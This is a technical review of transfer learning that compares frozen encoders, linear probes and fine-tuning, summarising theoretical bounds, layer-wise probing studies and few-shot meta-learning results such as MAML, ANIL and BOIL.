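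This result from Chua and colleagues compares two ways of preparing an encoder, and does not prove that fine-tuning beats a frozen encoder on a new task. The failing method, which they call "FrozenRep", holds the encoder fixed across the source tasks during source training. The lower bound still applies if the developer afterwards retrains every weight on the new task. The same construction also allows a separate comparison of probing and fine-tuning. A linear readout on the badly prepared encoder can never get below an error of 1/2, because it has no access to the shared part. Retraining every weight achieves a lower error once n is a few times d.

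The result also doesn't cover few-shot learning in the usual sense, because both the lower bound and the faster rate require at least about d examples of the new task. For inputs with 768 coordinates, that means many hundreds of examples, while a 5-way, 1-shot episode has five. The result depends on the encoder being limited to k features. An encoder with 2k features would have kept both subspaces, and a frozen linear readout on it would have learned each new task with an error of about 2kσ²/n.

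Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, calculate how much disagreement between tasks sharing can tolerate. Each of T tasks has n examples and its own k-dimensional subspace, and h is the largest distance of any of these subspaces from a common one, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the tasks have signals of similar strength, no method can guarantee an error in the weights smaller, up to constants, than the lesser of

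√(dk/(nT)) + √(k/n) + h  and  √(d/n)

The error from learning one task alone is √(d/n). These errors are distances, so squaring them gives the earlier rates. With d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 1,000 and n = 4,000, sharing gives 0.1 + h and learning alone gives 0.5, so sharing helps while h is below about 0.4. With 100,000 examples per task, the threshold falls to about 0.08. The more data a task has, the closer its representation must be to the common one before sharing helps. Tian and colleagues also give an efficient method that reaches the best possible rate without requiring h in advance.

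Low-rank adapters such as LoRA have a related problem. *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (Block, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) analyses it for linear models in which each task's true weight matrix is a common matrix A plus a task-specific matrix of rank k. Training a single matrix on all T source tasks gives A plus the average of their task-specific matrices. A new task differs from this by a matrix of rank k(T + 1), so an adapter of rank k cannot fit it. With k = 2 and three source tasks, the adapter would need rank 8.

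Block and colleagues instead give each source task its own adapter during training. With unlimited data from at least three tasks, the best solution is then A itself, and an adapter of rank k can fit any new task exactly. They prove that simple local optimisation finds a best solution only for two tasks. Their method also outperformed standard retraining of the language model RoBERTa on a set of conversations.

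### Overlap between the old rule and the new one

A single source task provides no diversity, so the outcome depends on how similar its rule is to the new one. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) solves this case exactly for linear networks with several layers. The source output is β_s·x and the new output is β_t·x, each with noise of variance σ². The weight vectors β_s and β_t are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. The inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, so only the rule changes.

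The source data are unlimited. When training starts from very small weights, the hidden layers end up computing a single feature, β_s·x, even though they are d units wide. A linear readout on the frozen network can only rescale this feature, and its expected error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The term sin²θ is the squared length of the part of β_t that the feature cannot represent. It is the simplest form of Tripuraneni and colleagues' new-task gap, and more data do not reduce it.

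Let ρ = n/d. Training the same network from scratch on the new task gives an error of (1 − ρ) + ρσ²/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1, and σ²/(ρ − 1) when ρ is above 1. Fine-tuning all the pre-trained weights instead adds (1 − ρ)(1 − 2cos θ) to this error when ρ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged when ρ is above 1. The table applies these formulas with d = 500 and σ² = 0.04, the values from Tahir and colleagues' experiments.

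| New examples | From scratch | Frozen, θ = 30° | Fine-tuned, θ = 30° | Frozen, θ = 70° | Fine-tuned, θ = 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

At 30°, the frozen network does almost as well as fine-tuning with 50 examples, but it hardly improves with more. At 70°, with either 50 or 250 examples, fine-tuning does worse than training from scratch. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the data do not constrain the weights in a fraction 1 − ρ of the directions. Training from scratch leaves those weights at zero, for an error of 1 − ρ. Fine-tuning leaves them at their source values, for an error of (1 − ρ)‖β_s − β_t‖², which equals (1 − ρ)(2 − 2cos θ). Fine-tuning therefore has the lower error only if cos θ is above 1/2, which means θ is below 60°.

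Near n = d, the comparison overstates the benefit of transfer. Without regularisation, the error of the network trained from scratch grows without limit there, so even a source task orthogonal to the new one appears to help. This effect disappeared when Tahir and colleagues regularised the network trained from scratch. Regularising the readout on the frozen network only raises its error when there are many examples, because the penalty shrinks the one useful feature.

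Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer ReLU networks. The new rule came from a network of 100 hidden units, and the source rule used only some of those units. When the source rule lacked more of the units, training from scratch needed fewer examples to overtake the frozen features.

### How strongly pre-training reshapes the features

The collapse to a single feature is an extreme case. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, vary how strongly pre-training changes the features of very wide networks. By "fine-tuning" they mean training a readout on the frozen features, which this report calls linear probing.

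In their two-layer linear model, pre-training on unlimited source data keeps all d input directions and amplifies the source direction by an amount χ, which grows with the strength of feature learning. The error of a readout on these frozen features, for noiseless outputs and ρ below 1, simplifies to

(1 − ρ)[sin²θ + cos²θ/(1 + χρ)²]

This error never exceeds 1 − ρ, the error from scratch, so pre-training cannot hurt in this model. With ρ = 0.5 and χ = 10, the error is 0.14 at 30° and 0.44 at 70°, compared with 0.5 from scratch. A network that has collapsed to the source direction has errors of 0.25 and 0.88 at the same angles. The encoder is frozen in both cases, and the difference comes from whether pre-training kept the directions the source task did not use.

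This guarantee fails when source data are limited, because pre-training also fits chance patterns in the sample and so amplifies a random direction along with the source direction. Suppose the network has collapsed to one feature, there are half as many source examples as input dimensions, and the new task has no overlap with the random direction. The error on the new task is then 1 − cos²θ/2. Even if the new rule is identical to the old one (θ = 0), the frozen network has an error of 0.5, no matter how many new examples the readout is trained on.

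Lauditi and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They pre-trained on one pair of classes, then fitted a readout to another pair that shared one class with the first. Stronger feature learning in pre-training lowered the error when the new task had few images, but made little difference when it had many. Separately, they trained all the weights on 200 images of two new classes. Networks pre-trained on 10,000 images of two other classes had a lower error than networks that started from random weights, whatever the strength of feature learning on the new task.

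For nonlinear rules, pre-training can fail to help even when the angle between the relevant directions is small. Lauditi and colleagues pre-trained a network on a polynomial of degree 5 along one direction, then trained all its weights on a polynomial of degree 2 along another direction that had an overlap of 0.8 with the first. Pre-training gave no benefit over a random start, which they attribute to high-degree features that the simpler rule did not need. Pre-training on a linear rule did help the network learn a quadratic rule along the same direction.

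## Experiments that keep the inputs and change the rule

In theory, an encoder can fit its source task perfectly and still lack, or only weakly represent, the information a new rule requires. To measure how much this matters in trained networks, we need to compare encoders that perform equally well on the source task, so that source performance can't explain a difference on new rules. Meng and colleagues ran such tests on image encoders. After source training, they discarded the head, froze the encoder and fitted a new readout to each new rule.

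Meng and colleagues compare encoders trained on the source task with different objectives. A source-only encoder learns just that task. A state-trained encoder also learns, through a second head, to produce vectors from which each input's "state" can be predicted. The state is a label that groups inputs, as colour and shape group the four objects. Meng and colleagues discard this second head too before testing. The readouts for the new rules then learn from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples per state, and "low-shot reuse" is the average score across these five amounts.

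### Equal on the old task, unequal on new rules

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, nine matched pairs of encoders differed by an average of 0.0036 on the source task, but the state-trained encoders scored 0.1718 higher when reused with few training examples. This second gap was 0.0768 when the source task was ordinary classification, on which the two kinds of encoder had accuracies of 75.4% and 76.0%.

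A separate controlled experiment shows what the new rules look like. Each input has one of three states, called match, mismatch and unknown, and each rule asks a yes-or-no question about two inputs:

- Is at least one of them a match?
- Is at least one a mismatch?
- Is at least one unknown?
- Do both have the same state?

Two inputs can combine in six ways if their order does not matter. Each test withholds one combination from both source training and the readout's examples, then evaluates the readout on it. For instance, the readout might learn "at least one match" from the other five combinations and then be tested on a mismatch with an unknown, where the correct output is no. The test therefore changes a little more than the rule, since the states are familiar but the combination is new.

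State training raised low-shot reuse on these rules by 0.1715 (95% confidence interval 0.099 to 0.259). With full supervision, the gain was 0.0241, with an interval that includes zero (−0.026 to 0.099). More labels could not have made up for distinctions that the source-only encoders had lost altogether, so the smaller gap suggests that these encoders had mostly kept the distinctions, but in a form that required more examples to train a readout.

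Measurements of the state itself fit this interpretation. In matched runs, a readout trained to name the three states scored 0.55 out of 1 on source-only encoders and 0.96 on state-trained ones. Low-shot reuse rose from 0.65 to 0.84 with state training. Extra training alone did not produce the improvement. When Meng and colleagues gave the second head random labels, reuse was 0.58 lower than with the correct labels, and when they shuffled the real state labels among the inputs, it was 0.66 lower. Both results were far below those of the source-only encoders.

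State training can also reduce low-shot reuse. On Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated images of simple objects, all 15 encoders reached a source accuracy of 100%. Meng and colleagues then tested them on 1,004 combinations of a new rule and a test case, where the rule did not depend on the protected state. Low-shot reuse was 0.6410 for the source-only encoders and 0.6040 for the state-trained ones, and the source-only encoders scored higher in all five training runs. With full supervision, the difference shrank to 0.0028. A likely reason is that state training made features prominent that these rules did not need.

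Another CIFAR-100 experiment varied how fine the protected distinctions were. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 coarse classes of five, such as five kinds of flower. At the lowest of five levels, the extra label in source training did not separate the five kinds, and at the highest it separated all of them. Average reuse rose at every step, from 0.267 to 0.321 for ResNet-18 and from 0.281 to 0.326 for DenseNet-121, both standard image networks. The encoders at the lowest level still reached more than 80% of the highest score, so they contained most of what the readouts used even without the extra label.

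### Information that a shared readout cannot use

Meng and colleagues applied reversible transformations to the coordinates of a frozen representation, which altered the vectors without removing any information from them. They used one transformation for all inputs, divided the inputs among two, four or eight transformations, or varied the transformation from input to input. The readout received the transformed vectors without information about which transformation had been applied to each.

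| Transformations in use | Low-shot reuse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One, the same for every input | 0.4099 |
| Two | 0.3449 |
| Four | 0.2679 |
| Eight | 0.1836 |
| Varying from input to input | 0.0154 |

Applying the same transformation to every input did no harm, but mixing several caused the same problem as the colour coordinate whose meaning varied between photographs. When Meng and colleagues identified and reversed each input's transformation, reuse returned to 0.4096 in every case.

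They imposed these transformations after training, so the experiment doesn't show how often encoders develop such inconsistencies on their own. A milder version may occur in networks trained on the board game Othello. A network can represent the piece on a square by its color or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that probes give different results for these two descriptions. If a network uses the second, the coordinate for a black piece changes sign every turn. A linear readout for "black" then fails, although a nonlinear readout that also uses the turn could succeed.

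### What designed rules leave open

To build a state-trained encoder, a developer must know which distinctions later rules will need and have labels for those distinctions during source training. Meng and colleagues had this knowledge and these labels because they designed the states and the rules together. Developers who release a general-purpose encoder usually have neither, and the Shapes3D result shows that protecting the wrong distinctions does harm.

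Meng and colleagues excluded 1,008 of the 2,032 candidate cases on Shapes3D because a readout given the true states would still have answered incorrectly. They excluded 3 of 24 cases in the three-state experiment for the same reason. These exclusions keep the comparison fair, since a failure on the remaining cases reflects the encoder. But the average scores cover only rules that suit the readout, so they can't show how often no linear readout could learn a rule used in practice.

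None of these comparisons includes an encoder fine-tuned on the new rule, so they don't measure how much unfreezing would have helped. The encoders in the five-level CIFAR-100 experiment were also small, with 128 output features. An encoder trained on millions of varied images is more likely to keep many distinctions, but the evidence about such encoders comes mostly from studies of their internals.

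### Where in the network distinctions fade

An encoder computes its vector in layers, and a developer can attach a linear readout to any of them. If a readout on an early layer learns a new task better than one on the last layer, the layers in between have discarded information the task needs or made it harder to use. Most studies that compare layers this way test new classes rather than new rules on old inputs. They are still relevant because a new class also depends on distinctions that source training may not have rewarded.

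Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained deep networks to classify small photographs and then probed every layer. In a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer already reached at least 98% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the representation. Vectors for images of the same class moved closer together, and the number of directions in which all the vectors varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes.

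They then froze the network and trained linear probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it, as did the number of directions in which the representations varied. The bound on fixed features suggests why, since a linear readout of vectors that vary in only ten directions can use only about ten dimensions. But the count ignores any direction whose variance is below a thousandth of the largest, so a distinction could remain in such a direction at up to about 3% of the scale of the strongest one. Linear probe accuracy can't establish whether the tunnel erased such distinctions or only shrank them.

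Tunnel length depended on the source task. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, but training the 19-layer network on five times as many images of ten classes made no difference. In simple fully connected networks, adding layers only lengthened the tunnel. This fits the idea that source training preserves the distinctions its labels require and puts little pressure on the network to preserve others.

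In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far this carries over to larger training sets. They trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes, mostly on image collections the networks had not been trained on. For each network, they divided the accuracy at the layer just before the classifier by the accuracy at the best layer. By their thresholds, 39 networks had a strong tunnel (a ratio below 80%) and four had practically none. All the networks trained on CIFAR images had tunnels.

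Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the share kept from 64% to 78%. An 11-layer network kept 89%, compared with 69% for a similar 17-layer one. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 training images over more classes shortened the tunnel considerably. Adding images of the same classes had a smaller effect. Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. Only two, both versions of ResNet-50, had a tunnel, and it was weak. They conclude that the tunnel shrinks as the training data become more diverse and can disappear.

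Diverse data do not guarantee success, because the training settings matter too. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The scores can first be divided by a number called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the network must produce much larger scores to be confident. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found that networks do this by amplifying a few directions in layer after layer, which leaves the others relatively weak. Starting training with small scores has the same effect.

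The table compares ordinary training with training that starts from small scores. "Directions" is the number of directions in which the class scores vary appreciably. "Accuracy lost" is the difference in accuracy between a probe on the best layer and a probe on the last layer, as a share of the best layer's accuracy, measured on data from outside the training distribution.

| Training data | Network | Directions, ordinary | Directions, small scores | Accuracy lost, ordinary | Accuracy lost, small scores |
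|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

These differences appeared even where the networks had similar accuracy on their own classes. This is possible because two directions can be enough to separate any number of classes, as Masarczyk and colleagues prove. For example, a network could assign each class its own angle on a circle and score an input by how closely it lines up with each angle. The right class would always have the highest score, and scaling up the scores enough would make the prediction confident. Such a network would classify its source images perfectly, but its scores would contain almost nothing else that a linear readout could use.

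Architecture also affects which layer is best. Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, fine-tuned six pre-trained image networks on 15 classes of CIFAR-100, then tested each layer on five kinds of flower that were absent from both pre-training and fine-tuning. The best layer was an early one in ViT and the last one in Swin. The layers ranked similarly when the test was repeated on identifying the artists of Chinese calligraphy.

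The same networks show how much the readout matters. ViT and Swin had accuracies of 97% and 95% on the 15 trained classes. On the five flowers, linear probes trained with 500 labelled examples reached 90% for ViT and 67% for Swin, compared with 20% for guessing. Dyballa and colleagues also sorted the flower images into five clusters without using labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters' agreement with the true classes was only 0.26 for ViT and 0.04 for Swin. Swin's representation therefore contained information about the flower classes, most of which the clustering missed.

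In current general-purpose models, probes still score a little lower on the final output than at the best earlier point. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probes on 15 image models and nine language models, testing each layer's output and several points inside each layer. For a mid-sized version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, the best point beat the final output by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.0 on quick line drawings. They picked the best point using the test scores, so these gains are upper limits. Across the 18 image datasets, the gain was larger on the harder ones. It was smaller for models with more pre-training, although those models also differ in other ways.

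In the image models, the best point was most often a set of hidden units inside a layer, which usually contains more numbers than the layer's output. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the linear readout more features rather than from information the final output lacks. Extra width can't explain the result for language models, because the best fixed choice there, a normalised vector about 60% of the way through the network, has the same width as the final output. It improved average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The output of the layer at the same depth did worse in all nine models, although only a rescaling and one feedforward step separate the two. Odonnat and colleagues tested only linear readouts, so a nonlinear readout on the final vector might recover some of these gains.

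### From orbits to forces

If freezing were the only obstacle, fine-tuning should give the right new rule on familiar inputs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which its only task was to predict the next positions. It explained more than 99.99% of the variance in positions in new systems. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet from the same kind of sequence. By Newton's law this force is

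F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The first test used the planets of the real solar system and gave the model the correct force at 1% of the points. The model predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and copied from the two most similar labelled points, predicted them well, so the labels were enough for a learner with the right description of each point. Vafa and colleagues had also scaled the forces so that the largest on each path was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. This left only a direction and a dependence on distance, both of which follow from the positions in the input.

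In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. Such a program returns some formula for any set of numbers, so this one does not describe what the network computes. But the differences among the five formulas do show that the predictions followed no simple common law.

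This second test is harder to interpret than the first because the comparison method received each planet's mass directly. The model could learn the mass only from two labelled points in each test system, since a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. But the result was also poor when Vafa and colleagues trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. They did not try a frozen encoder with a new readout, so the experiments can't show whether the orbit model lacked the needed quantities or had them in a form that fine-tuning failed to use.

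A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traces the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. The model therefore had to learn from data that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places, and it learned this only partly. The four objects had the same problem when each had its own coordinate. Input length also mattered, because transformers given a long stretch of the orbit learn its overall geometric shape, as in Kepler's laws, while those given only a short stretch learn a local rule based on forces. The same architecture can thus learn either description, depending on choices made before anyone specifies the new task.

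Vafa and colleagues also used Othello to study which distinctions survive pre-training. They trained networks to predict the next move, then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had wrong squares but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. Next-move training does little to make a network distinguish between two such boards, because the same moves can come next in both.

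To test this on many new rules, they labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled game openings, and repeated this for 100 random labellings. They measured how well the network's predictions distinguished different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.84, and one that had learned to play scored 0.62. Pre-training lowered this score in all five types of network, and the networks failed to distinguish boards more often when those boards had the same legal moves. But in four of the five, pre-training made predictions more consistent when different move orders led to the same board, so those networks did learn something about the board from it. Networks that did better on the two measures combined also learned other functions of the board more accurately, such as which colour has more pieces.

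## Few-shot tests on classes similar to the training classes

Researchers have tested frozen encoders far more often on new classes than on new rules, usually with few-shot episodes. The best-known benchmark, miniImageNet, has 600 photographs of each of 100 classes of object. Researchers train on 64 classes, use 16 to choose settings, and build the test episodes from the remaining 20. From 2017 to about 2023, they used such benchmarks to debate whether a network must change its features for each new episode or can reuse the ones it has. Most of the networks were small by current standards, and most had been trained only on the benchmark's own classes.

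### MAML's two loops

Much of the argument concerned model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. MAML searches for starting weights θ from which a few steps of gradient descent work well on any of the tasks.

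It does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the network starts at θ and takes one or more gradient steps on the labelled examples of task i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then computes the loss of each adapted copy on other examples of the same task, and moves the shared starting point to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The second gradient is with respect to θ, but the loss depends on the adapted weights θᵢ′, so computing the gradient means differentiating through the inner step, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML needs less computation because it omits these derivatives. On a new task, only the inner loop runs.

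A model with a single weight θ shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ² and task B has the loss (θ − 1)². Training on both at once gives θ = 2/3, which solves neither task. MAML with an inner step size of 0.5 gives θ = 0, which already solves A. One gradient step from there solves B, because the gradient of B's loss at 0 is −2 and 0 − 0.5 × (−2) = 1.

These equations do not determine which layers adapt. Finn and colleagues remarked that changing mainly the top layer could be enough if the internal representation suits many tasks.

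### Removing the inner loop

The head has to change in MAML because every episode reassigns the outputs. The first output might stand for dogs in one episode and airplanes in the next. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu et al., 2019) tested whether the encoder changes as well. They trained a network with four convolutional layers by MAML, then blocked the inner loop from updating those layers at test time. Accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet episodes fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The second drop is larger than the variation between training runs, so the inner loop had improved the encoder slightly.

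They also compared each layer's output before and after the inner loop. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted combinations of units in the two versions that rise and fall together, and gives a similarity from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The pattern was the same a third of the way through training.

Raghu and colleagues then simplified the method in two steps. ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop) updates only the head in the inner loop, during both training and testing. NIL (No Inner Loop) removes the head from an ANIL-trained network at test time. It compares a query's vector with each support vector by cosine similarity and uses the similarities to weight the support labels. The table includes results on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

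| Method | Weights that change for a new task | miniImageNet 5-way, 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-way, 5-shot | Omniglot 20-way, 1-shot | Omniglot 20-way, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All | 46.9% | 63.1% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| ANIL | Head only | 46.7% | 61.5% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| NIL | None | 48.0% | 62.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

NIL still has a new readout in every episode, since the support vectors and their labels serve as one. It does about as well as full MAML even though its encoder is completely fixed. ANIL also did at least as well as MAML on three simulated control problems. In one of them, a robot must run forwards or backwards depending on the task, so the inputs are familiar but the correct actions change. However, both directions occur in training, which favours an encoder that keeps the information needed for each.

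Raghu and colleagues found a similar pattern in published results for networks that adapt without weight updates. One-shot accuracy on miniImageNet was 44.2% with the full context embeddings of Vinyals and colleagues and 41.2% when the network encoded each image separately.

### Training the encoder by ordinary classification

If the encoder stays fixed at test time, meta-learning can help only by producing a better encoder beforehand. Two studies compared meta-learning with ordinary classification, in which a network learns to distinguish all the training classes at once. The developer then freezes the encoder and fits a new head to each episode.

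*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) reimplemented four meta-learning methods with the same four-layer encoder. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, the frozen encoder with a new linear head reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for MAML and 66.6% for the best of the four methods. Using a head that scores classes by cosine similarity, in both training and testing, raised the frozen encoder's accuracy to 66.4%. With one example per class, the linear head fell further behind MAML, at 42.1% against 46.5%, while the cosine head reached 48.2%.

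Earlier comparisons had made the frozen encoder look worse than it was. Adding random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images raised its five-shot accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, a gain larger than any meta-learning method's lead over the improved version. When Chen and colleagues used deeper encoders, the differences between methods shrank on photographs of bird species, and some meta-learning methods fell behind the frozen encoder on five-shot miniImageNet.

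*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a deeper network, the 12-layer ResNet-12, and fitted a logistic regression to its frozen vectors in each episode. It also tested self-distillation, in which a second network with the same architecture learns to match the first one's class probabilities as well as the true labels. Those probabilities contain information about which classes resemble each other. The table compares the paper's results with those of MetaOptNet, one of the strongest meta-learning methods of the time, which used the same type of encoder. Each cell gives one-shot, then five-shot accuracy in 5-way episodes.

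| Benchmark | MetaOptNet | Ordinary classification | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 62.6%, 78.6% | 62.0%, 79.6% | 64.8%, 82.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 66.0%, 81.6% | 69.7%, 84.4% | 71.5%, 86.0% |
| CIFAR-FS | 72.6%, 84.3% | 71.5%, 86.0% | 73.9%, 86.9% |
| FC100 | 41.1%, 55.5% | 42.6%, 59.1% | 44.6%, 60.9% |

CIFAR-FS and FC100 both split the classes of CIFAR-100. FC100 and tieredImageNet keep related classes on the same side of the split, which makes the test classes less like the training classes.

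MetaOptNet also fits a linear classifier to fixed vectors in each episode, so this table compares two ways of training an encoder. For the effect of freezing, Tian and colleagues cite an earlier study that fine-tuned a wide ResNet on the support images and reached 57.7% on one-shot miniImageNet. They reached 61.1% with the same architecture and a frozen encoder. The two groups' training methods may also have differed, but freezing plausibly helps when there are only five labelled images to fine-tune on.

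Raghu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary classification. In their miniImageNet tests, it gave 39.7% one-shot and 54.4% five-shot accuracy, well below ANIL's 48.0% and 62.2%. The readout explains part of the disagreement. Raghu and colleagues used NIL's similarity-weighted readout, and Tian and colleagues found that replacing a nearest-neighbour readout with logistic regression on vectors scaled to length 1 raised five-shot accuracy from 70.0% to 79.3%. The training recipe may explain more of it, since the 54.4% almost exactly matches what Chen and colleagues got from ordinary classification before they added crops, flips and colour changes.

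### Changing the encoder under a fixed head

*BOIL* (Body Only update in Inner Loop; Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reverses ANIL by updating the encoder in the inner loop and freezing the head. The table shows five-shot accuracy for a four-layer network trained and tested on different classes from the same collection.

| Collection | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
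| tieredImageNet | 64.7% | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Car models | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| Bird species | 69.7% | 70.9% | 76.0% |

BOIL's features change in the inner loop. Oh and colleagues tested this by removing the head and assigning each query to the class whose average support vector was most similar to the query's vector. On miniImageNet, accuracy with BOIL's encoder rose from 32.0% before the inner loop to 64.6% after it, while accuracy with MAML's encoder stayed between 64 and 65%. Most of the change in BOIL was in the last convolutional layer.

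Much of this change in the features happens because the head is frozen. The encoder has to move photographs of dogs into the region that the head maps to the label dogs have in this episode. In the toy example with swapped names, a learner with a frozen head would have to reverse the colour coordinate, although a new head would have been enough. A large change in the features therefore does not imply that the old features failed to separate the classes.

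On miniImageNet, the unadapted features seem to have been good enough. ANIL's encoder scored 66.1% with no adaptation in the test without a head, compared with 64.6% for BOIL's adapted encoder with the same readout and 66.5% for the complete BOIL method. Most of BOIL's advantage over ANIL on this benchmark therefore disappears when ANIL uses a better readout.

The gains on cars and birds are larger and are better evidence for changing the encoder. Telling one car model from another may depend on details that a small encoder represents only weakly. But a deeper encoder again reduced the difference. With ResNet-12, BOIL's lead over ANIL on cars fell from 13.2 points to 4.5, even though Oh and colleagues had modified the network to suit BOIL. They acknowledge that their training settings favoured BOIL, but report that BOIL still wins when each method uses its own best settings.

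### Matching architecture and training

Many of these comparisons used different encoders, optimisers and amounts of training for the methods they compared. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, removed those differences. On each of 21 few-shot benchmarks, they trained one network by ordinary classification and another by MAML, with the same architecture and optimiser, until both had converged. For each task, they then gave the first network a new head on its frozen encoder and ran MAML's inner loop on the second for five or ten steps.

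They measured the difference as an effect size:

d = (mean accuracy of pre-training − mean accuracy of MAML) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is calculated across tasks and pooled over the two methods. Miranda and colleagues treated a difference of less than one percentage point, usually a d of about 0.06, as no difference.

They also estimated how diverse each benchmark's tasks were. They represented each task as a vector of how sensitive a fixed network's predictions on that task are to each of the network's weights. A benchmark's diversity is the average cosine distance between the vectors for pairs of its tasks. Most of the high-diversity benchmarks combined several image collections.

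| Task diversity | Pre-training better | MAML better | No difference | Average d where the methods differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 |
| High | 6 | 18 | 18 | −0.105 |

Pre-training did better on average when diversity was low, and MAML did better when it was high. Both average differences are small, corresponding to less than two percentage points at the usual conversion. The counts overstate the evidence because many comparisons repeat a benchmark with a different number of steps or a different version of MAML.

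Results on single benchmarks varied far more than the averages. Pre-training won clearly on flowers and textures, with d above 1 in some runs, and MAML won by similar margins on aircraft and birds. Task diversity does not explain this variation well. MAML won every comparison on CIFAR-FS, FC100 and aircraft, the three benchmarks with the least diverse tasks, which is the reverse of the overall trend.

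The two methods in this study differ both in how they train the encoder and in whether they update it for a new task, so either difference could explain MAML's advantage on some benchmarks. Raghu and colleagues found that MAML's encoder hardly changes at test time, so the advantage could come from better fixed features. Running the MAML-trained networks with frozen encoders on the same benchmarks would separate the two explanations.

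### Why fixed embeddings do well in these episodes

The output mappings in a few-shot benchmark all depend only on which test class an image belongs to. miniImageNet has 20 test classes. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of them and 120 ways to assign those five to five outputs, which makes about 1.86 million mappings. Unlike with the parities, a linear readout could express all of these mappings with just 20 features, one per class.

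Tian and colleagues give a similar explanation for their method's success. The classes in these benchmarks are mutually exclusive, both within and across tasks, so a developer can merge all the training tasks into one large classification problem. When they trained the encoder with separate heads instead of on the merged problem, one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. Merging would be much less natural if some tasks sorted the four toy objects by colour and others by shape, because the same object would belong to different groups in different tasks.

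The classes in a test episode are natural categories like those the encoder learned to separate in training, not arbitrary groups that put some dogs with some boats and the remaining dogs with the remaining boats. The encoder may still confuse two of the new categories, but the benchmark gives little reason to expect that it has systematically discarded the information needed to tell them apart. Much of the one-shot error seems to come from having too few examples, since the same frozen encoder of Tian and colleagues went from 62.0% accuracy with one example per class to 79.6% with five.

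The test images also resemble the training images. Chen and colleagues objected in 2019 that the evaluation is unrealistic because the test classes come from the same dataset as the training classes. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured how much this improves results. They point out that all the characters in Omniglot are black-and-white handwriting, and that miniImageNet's classes include similar animals, such as meerkats and ferrets.

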